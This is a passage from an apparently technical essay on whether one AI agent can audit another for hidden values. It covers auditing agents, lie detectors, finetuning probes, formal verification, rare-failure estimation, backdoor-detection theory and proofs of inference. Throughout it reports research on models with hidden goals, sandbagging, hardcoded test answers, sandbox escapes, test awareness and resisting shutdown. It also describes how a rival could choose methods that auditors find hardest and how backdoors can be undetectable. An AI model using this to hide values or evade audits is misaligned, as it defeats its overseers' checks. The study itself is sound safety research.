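One cause was that the agent hardly used the tools it had. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could write the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

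Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. When it had Petri's records, it questioned the target about a third as often. The records helped it notice that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But its success with animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

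In other runs the agent saw the evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking whether evidence fits it.

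A better agent than Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best available, would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But A would still need a tool that produces evidence about B, and there was little sign of such a tool for the hardest models.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Training on one narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may therefore be easier to audit than a model whose values developed throughout its training.

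Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects an auditor's ability to find a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. Any difference in how easily an auditor found the quirk would then come mostly from the training method.

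The results varied widely with the training method. Readings from an activation oracle led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The average was 10.8 per cent for the most realistic method, in which the researchers altered data in the model's original post-training to be consistent with the quirk, instead of adding a separate round at the end. It was 16.3 per cent when models of a different family learned a quirk from the answers of a model that already had it, and 5.6 per cent if the first model had learned the quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This last method needs few resources, so a rival could also use it to plant and hide a value.

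Other changes had no consistent effect. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated training data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly moved in four. The strongest results generally required comparing the test model with its version from before the quirk was planted. If a value grew gradually during B's training, there may be no earlier version of B without it. The quirks were harmless and the models very small, so the percentages may not apply to B.

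A planted behaviour can also come with damage to the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published test models and found that their conversation scores had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. A judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more of the quirk in those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so such damage does not necessarily make a planted behaviour easier to spot.

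Wang and colleagues then had an agent audit 163 models with planted medical biases. Some tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. With black-box access, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A white-box tool picked up more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical competence, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

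These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences. But the correlations suggest that A can't allow for unrealistic targets by adjusting AuditBench's success rates by a fixed amount, because greater realism made some audits harder and others easier.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, picks out surprising answers and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

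The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It made these estimates with and without an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two main target models. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

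The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never the connection between them. In cases where the edit changed the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words stated a cause and its effect only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a narrowly planted quirk shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model is hiding the word "gold", for example, an auditor can list the concepts active just before it answers and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. Similar strategies work on models from the 2025 game. But in the new experiments the causes were features of the prompt, so nothing in the activations looked out of place.

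Explaining a misread function differs from discovering that B wants to fill its share with something A abhors. The predictor could only read activations, not change them, and a tool could still help with questions that no edited prompt can answer. But the result weakens one argument for these tools, that their success with planted quirks shows they will also explain natural behaviour.

The tools may add little as a source of ideas for A to test. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four published cases where a tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Asking the model itself did not help either. Two small models learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, but another model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well.

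### Testing how readily a model learns a behaviour

Ordinary testing catches B misbehaving only if A finds a situation in which B misbehaves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require finding one. The auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour and trains a copy of the model on them, letting only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights change. If the model already has the disposition, changing a few weights may be enough to make it show the behaviour everywhere. A model without the disposition has more to learn, so it needs more weights or more training.

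If e(p) is the score that a judge gives the behaviour after training a fraction p of those weights, the measure is

R(p) = e(p) / e(1)

An R near 1 means that training the fraction worked almost as well as training the whole set. The auditor compares this R with the R for models that lack the behaviour, or for behaviours that the model is believed to lack.

In the cleanest test, the researchers trained five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only if its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. It might ignore a danger the user had mentioned or argue against being shut down. Its partner always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks brought out the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models. The researchers then trained 5 per cent of the weights on 450 examples that did not mention a lack of review. After this training, the model with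 the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. They came from smaller versions of AuditBench's hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO. The examples were merely related to the planted behaviour. For example, those for the model sceptical of AI regulation dismissed internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. However, the researchers had selected models that already showed their planted behaviour clearly.

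Two further tests involved natural behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adapter weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Gemma 3 27B can express distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so with fewer trained weights than two comparison models needed.

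This is promising for A, because it could test whether B would turn against it after a division of resources without having to stage the division. But A would have to suspect the behaviour already and be able to write examples of it. It would also need permission to train a copy of B, and a suitable comparison. Training too few weights teaches the model nothing, while training too many lets every model learn the behaviour. The best fraction to train was 3 to 10 per cent for most behaviours in the paired test, but 10 to 50 per cent for leaving tasks unfinished. Kane and colleagues have not established a miss rate or a false alarm rate. Even after a positive result, A would not know when B would act on the disposition.

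### Asking the model and checking for lies

A could also ask B what it values and try to detect whether the answer is a lie. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detection on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. They checked for the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and, for some types of model, in tasks outside the training. One type deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. On new maths problems, some of them disguised as interview puzzles, these models reasoned about underperforming 94 per cent of the time on average.

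The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the models trained to lie with their base models, which were prompted to lie.

| Lie detector | Lies prompted by instructions | Lies that came from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
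| Classifier using 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector that cleared 99 per cent of honest answers but caught only 31 per cent of lies would score 0.65. A language model that read the target's reasoning as well as its answer did better on the trained liars, scoring 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers, to verify the beliefs, had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. B may not write its reasoning down, or may be careful about what it writes.

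In a comparison of 31 models, all four methods worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. That is mildly good news for A, but the researchers did not test whether the trend holds for lies that come from training, and they did not train any model to evade the detectors.

Tests of this kind are also partly circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first know what it believes, so they can only include lies that someone can detect in at least one way. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could still be useful as part of an audit, but they do not think current ones can support a claim such as 95 per cent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

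### Internal inspection in Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research as one source of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The clearest reported numbers come from behavioural tests, in which Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

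The new model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Examining the model's internals could help, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 used interpretability to look for this unspoken recognition and for unspoken reasoning about the grader. Those findings could not be confirmed any other way, so the cards presented most of them with caveats.

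Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the stated reason was what models had done, not something researchers had found inside them. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rated the risk as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating for the newest model, though he calls marginal judgments about the company's risk categories "a function of vibes".

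Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four more modest claims. Three draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and on the specific processes it used to train these models. Only the fourth relies on its alignment assessment of the finished models. A could carry out a version of that assessment on B, but it has no comparable history with B and must take much of B's training on trust. Even with these advantages, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

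### An audit without an answer key

Suppose A runs the AuditBench agent 16 times on B and gets 160 guesses. In the hardest example above, the model sceptical of AI regulation, only one of 16 runs using chat alone included the right answer. The researchers could recognise it because they had planted the behaviour. A would have to investigate all 160 guesses, and the right one might look no more likely than the others.

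The agent would produce 10 guesses per run even for a model with no planted behaviour. All 56 AuditBench models had one, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. If A rejected B over any alarming guess, it could reject almost every partner. If A ignored guesses it couldn't confirm, it might discard the correct one.

B would probably be a harder target as well. Cooney and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks Llama 3.3 70B below a recent model with only 2 billion weights. Researchers had thought of the planted behaviours and could describe each in a sentence, whereas B's values might be hard for A to put into words. And if B's developer wanted to hide something, it could choose the training method that auditors find hardest. The 22.2 per cent average on AuditBench's hardest models is therefore a better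 starting point for A than the best tool's 58.0 per cent.

A could, however, put far more effort into an audit than went into these experiments. The AuditBench agent was small, wrote only 25,000 tokens per run and had at most one extra tool. Different tools found different behaviours, so a stronger agent with all of them would probably find more. A could also test a specific suspicion with targeted prompts or by training a copy of B on examples. But even if a much larger audit found nothing, B could still be like the models whose planted behaviour the agent hardly ever found.

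## Showing that no hidden value is present

A clean audit, however large, does not prove that B has no hidden value. If B builds on A's share in one clear test, the disposition exists. Its absence is a claim about everything B might do. If D is the set of inputs B could meet, A needs to know that

for every x in D, B's response to x is acceptable

and a single exception makes this false.

### Counting the inputs

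Suppose B has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them. Leaving out gibberish, which makes up most of these inputs, hardly helps, because even ten sensible choices at each position would leave 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the general rule that, in the worst case, a tester who sees only outputs needs a number of queries proportional to the size of D, which grows exponentially with input length.

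A therefore has to sample. If B fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution, the probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n clean tests, A can say with 95 per cent confidence that B's failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests put the rate below 0.3 per cent, and a million put it below three in a million. If B then makes ten million decisions of the same kind, it could still fail about 30 times. A would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion.

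The bound also holds only for the distribution that A sampled from. The AuditBench model that gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers would have passed any number of tests with other users. Likewise, tests that never include a division of resources don't bound how B would behave after one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, says that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes take this as proof that no agent can verify another's values.

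The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the hand-written delivery agent. It also doesn't apply to a network that accepts inputs of limited length and calculates with numbers of fixed precision. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so a procedure that tries them all will eventually finish with the right answer, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle. An agent that can write to an unlimited memory and run for any length of time is closer to the programs in the theorem, though any real memory is finite.

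### Proving properties of small networks

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum. Take a network with one input x and two such neurons:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

We can prove that y always equals x by checking two cases. If x is positive or zero, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = x.

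Checking these networks is hard because each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An input that makes a network break a rule is a short proof that it can, because anyone can run the network on that input, but there may be no short proof that a network can't break the rule.

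Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful facts about 45 prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. One was that a network always reports a clear path if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Their program split a neuron into its two cases only when it had to, and it could ignore many neurons.

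Today's best tools mostly use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input and work forward to the output, calculating a guaranteed range for each neuron. If the output range lies within the permitted values, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the state of the field and call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The networks in the competition included these:

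| Network | Weights | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a small region around a sentence and its rewordings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly |

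The vision transformers were kept to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. In the sentence task, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes the list as input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 11,000 times as many weights as VGG-16, and the VGG-16 proofs concern small changes to individual pictures.

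A needs a guarantee that holds everywhere, but few of the competition tasks require one. In one task that does, tools must show that a controller's safety condition holds in every state within set limits. The networks in that task have a few thousand weights and two to six inputs.

One entry in the competition, SobolBox, inferred absence from a search. It sampled inputs in an evenly spread pattern, looked nearby for extreme outputs, and declared a property safe if it found no violation. The organisers marked 55 of its results wrong. When they recounted, accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, its wrong results rose to 437 and its correct findings of safety fell from 1,122 to 740. The winning tool, which computes guaranteed bounds, had no wrong results in either count.

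The organisers did the second count because rounding differences made some counterexamples break a rule on one machine but not on another. So if A proves something about B's weights in exact arithmetic, A must also account for rounding on the hardware B will run on.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by limiting how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. But according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such limits reduce accuracy and still guarantee very little. They also weaken a transformer's ability to attend selectively to parts of its input, and much of its power comes from that ability. B would therefore have to give up some capability to become easier to verify.

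Even with an unlimited verifier, A would have to state exactly what to prove. "No pixel changes the label" is easy to translate into inequalities, but "B will not fill its share with something A abhors" is not. A could have a second network judge B's responses, then try to prove that the judge always approves. The proof would then have to cover both networks, and A would have to trust the judge on every response B could give.

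### Proofs built on an explanation

An auditor who knows how a network works can skip many cases when proving something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its task is to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies with different seeds, which on average were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

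Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one copy and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Mistakes are therefore most likely when the other numbers are just below the largest, and those cases need the most care in a proof. For the sequence 10, 5, 5, 5, the head gives the 10 more than 99 per cent of its attention, but for 10, 9, 9, 9, it gives the 10 only about 53 per cent.

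The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used the explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and use these to cover the rest | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

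The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees almost as much. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation would remove the unexplained parts, but these proofs give them whatever values would do the most harm. A more faithful explanation leaves less unexplained, so it tends to give a better guarantee for the same computation.

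This standard is much stricter than the ones in section 4, where a description could pass by predicting most of a neuron's strong activations. It is also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Small unexplained effects can reinforce one another across components, and an auditor who doesn't know how they combine has to assume in the proof that they do. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by 10 per cent, the error could grow about 117-fold. Even in the one-layer transformer, two strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent, while random guessing would score 1.6 per cent.

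*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test of explanations and cites later work on it by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al. A checking program receives the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A good explanation gives a high guarantee from a short calculation. If B offered A an explanation of B's network, A could test it without trusting B, because leaving something out could only lower the guarantee.

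But these guarantees cover only average performance. An accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows mistakes on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and B's hostility to A could appear on far fewer inputs. The method works with any score that A can define exactly, so A could score each response 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, but only a guarantee of 100 per cent would then rule out a hidden exception.

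### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A more modest aim is to estimate how often B would fail, even if A never sees it fail. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers of one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, they picked 256 tokens that a model would produce between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They knew the true rates from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

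In importance sampling, the first approach, the auditor draws inputs from a new distribution q, where failures are more common than in the original distribution p, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x). Suppose B fails on one input in a billion, and A finds a distribution that makes each of those inputs a million times more likely. In 10,000 draws, A should see about 10 failures. Each counts as a millionth, so the estimate is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000, which is again one in a billion.

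This works only if the auditor can find some inputs that cause the failure. The second approach, activation extrapolation, needs no such inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations just before the output, and estimates how often such activations would produce the rare token. The better of its two versions splits each set of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, so 65,000 recordings yield more than four billion artificial ones.

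Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because the search for inputs is sometimes hopeless. They describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

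*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a new extrapolation method for small transformers that breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the unwanted token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats.

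When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the strongest earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. The older method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risk might prefer a method that tends to overestimate. With such a method, A would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms about acceptable partners.

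Wu and Hilton had in mind a case much like B, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might behave well only while it sees signs of being in training. They suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to include every input the system could receive in use, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophe. So far, researchers have tested the estimation methods only on single tokens, whereas betraying A would probably take a long series of actions.

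An estimate also depends on its assumptions. If B's maker knew that A would treat two parts of the activations as independent, it could try to build a network in which they are dependent. Even a correct estimate for random inputs can mislead A if somebody chooses the inputs. If B turns hostile only on reading a certain password, that password may have a one in 10³⁰ chance of appearing in random text, but an ally of B can send it.

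### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A might do better to wait and examine each input as B receives it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
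3. The attacker makes an altered function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time. It sees the whole function and has to say which pair it has.

A class of functions is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with at least that probability against every attacker. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can reach is

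max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d is 1,000, the defender loses roughly one game in a thousand when ε is one in a million, but may do no better than guessing when ε is one in a thousand.

The winning strategy is to learn new functions from samples of the one received and compare their outputs with its output on the suspicious input. The samples will rarely include an input on which f and f* differ, so the new functions will usually give the same output as f. If most of them disagree with the function received, the defender flags the input. A rarer trigger is harder to find with random tests but easier for this defender to detect, because a function with such a narrow exception is unusual and the relearned versions tend to lose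 the exception.

The strategy has serious limits for A. In its general form it takes exponential time. If B were a large network, it would also work only for extremely rare triggers, because a network's VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. And in the game the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f, whereas a real rival can choose its own. Without this rule the two functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

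Christiano and colleagues also give a defence for decision trees that needs no learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each path ends in a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives only one input in 2³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that an ordinary input lands at least that deep is less than one in a million. To make a very narrow exception, the attacker needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original is unlikely to have one at a trigger chosen at random. The defender checks how deep the input went and raises the alarm if it went too far.

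They call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender looks at how the function reached its answer. Interpretability might provide this kind of defence for neural networks, but there are few examples. Thomas Read found an obstacle to one possible defence, which is to flag inputs that produce unusual patterns inside the function. Read's example is a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, although each of its parts receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight.

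Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do appreciably better than guessing for logic circuits in general. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a restricted class of feedforward networks, some alterations are undetectable even to an inspector who sees every weight.

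### Ordinary training and a deliberate rival

These results do not show that ordinary training hides values. A problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in practice, as it was for the aircraft networks. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense that its workings are hard to reverse-engineer.

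A developer who audits its own model also knows how the model was made. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and data might be enough to find a trigger despite the obfuscation. In their circuit example, a defender who also had the secret key behind the altered function could easily find the trigger.

A rival is different because it may deliberately produce the worst case. B's maker, or B itself if it can train a successor, could study the methods A is likely to use and look for a network that defeats them. One such network is enough, and the rival can withhold the training records. A therefore can't dismiss the theorems by arguing that such networks would never arise by accident.

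Still, a rival may be unable to do in practice what a theorem shows is possible. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues does not cover the transformers behind today's language models, and it concerns how a network treats particular inputs, which is much simpler than a goal pursued over years. B would have to hide a value from A and still be able to plan with it. It would also have to prepare before the audit, possibly without knowing all of A's methods. A clean audit should therefore reassure A more when B had less skill and time to hide something.

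### Removing a value without finding it

A might not need to detect a hidden value if it could remove the value anyway. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, without detecting it.

For example, suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user wants f(x) but suspects that somebody has tampered with the network's answer for that x. The user picks r at random, asks the network for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. If the rule is f(x) = 3x, with x = 7 and r = 5, the network returns 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, which is 3 × 7. If the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock, each question on its own is completely random, so tampering can't target the x that the user cares about. If the network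 is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the result is wrong at most 0.2 per cent of the time, whichever x the user chose.

The user never looks at the weights or learns whether anyone tampered with them. The method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers, whatever the attacker did to the network. According to Christiano and colleagues, the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and some others with a suitable mathematical structure. No such pattern is known for questions like how B should treat A's share, and A and B may not even agree on the correct answers.

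A could try cruder remedies, such as retraining B on examples of good conduct, but these wouldn't prove that B has no hidden value, and B would have to consent to them. If B has a hidden value, it wants to keep it, because an agent without that value would use B's share for something else. An honest B may also refuse, because the treatment could damage its abilities or change values it has openly declared, and because it would have to trust A not to add anything of its own. A therefore learns little from a refusal about whether B has a hidden value.

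## Getting a rival's true weights, and keeping them unchanged

If B hands over the weights of some milder agent, A can read them perfectly and still know nothing about B. Before relying on an audit, A has to find out four things:

- whether B runs these weights
- whether B runs anything else beside them
- whether B will keep using them unchanged
- whether the agents that B builds later will share them.

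The program a machine runs is a physical fact, so A could try to learn it by observation. With access to B's hardware, A could copy the contents of the memory, or attach a probe to the processor and work out the program from the signals. That might work for one simple chip, but large AI systems run on many chips. B could also let A read the weights directly on the machine B is talking from. But that machine might hold an edited copy while the original runs elsewhere, and another copy might be stored offline, set to start on a certain date.

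A could also run the file it received and compare the copy's answers with B's. A mismatch would expose a fake, but a match proves little, because a dishonest B can run the same file and pass on its answers until it chooses to stop. B would then be running two agents, which takes more computing than running one, so A might catch B by timing its replies. But A would need to know very precisely what hardware B has and how fast B's software can run on it.

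Advanced AIs might solve this problem in ways nobody can foresee, as some people expect, but they might also find unforeseen ways to fake the evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, work out what agents could achieve by reading each other's code. They acknowledge that an agent would first have to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

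### Proving which weights produced an answer

B can start by committing to a file of weights. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and gives A the string. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If A later audits a file that produces this string, that file is the one B committed to, though B might never run it.

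A proof of inference fills this gap. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that B has to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt, and r a random seed that B did not choose. A could check the claim by repeating the whole computation, but there are cheaper ways. Suppose B claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, M and N, gives the grid P, and each grid has n rows and n columns. Computing the product in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A can instead pick a random list of n numbers, v, and compare M(Nv) with Pv, which takes 3n². For n = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion, and a wrong P will almost certainly fail the comparison.

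Sable uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one random point. B then has to show that the committed weights give the right value at that point, which A can check without having the weights.

The method needs exact arithmetic, which ordinary inference doesn't provide. Floating-point results depend on the order of operations. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and in a language model such a difference can change a word and then everything after it. Solberg therefore converts the network to a version that uses only whole numbers. On one collection of text, the original and converted versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.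 That is good enough for many uses, but A would have to audit the converted network, which is a slightly different agent from the original.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a similar prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The figures below come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

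| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Cost of proving, compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | about 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | about 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 19 to 56 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two overhead figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both systems are far faster than earlier ones. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a model that FlashProve handles at about 110 tokens per second. If the hardware was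 comparable, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast.

FlashProve has several gaps that matter to A. By default, a proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling. B could also cut a reply short and still pass. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and where the reply stops, but its proofs leak information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret set of weights.

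Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove replies from ordinary floating-point systems without modifying those systems, which would remove the need for a converted network. Others need to check this claim, because the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and one of its main proofs covers a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

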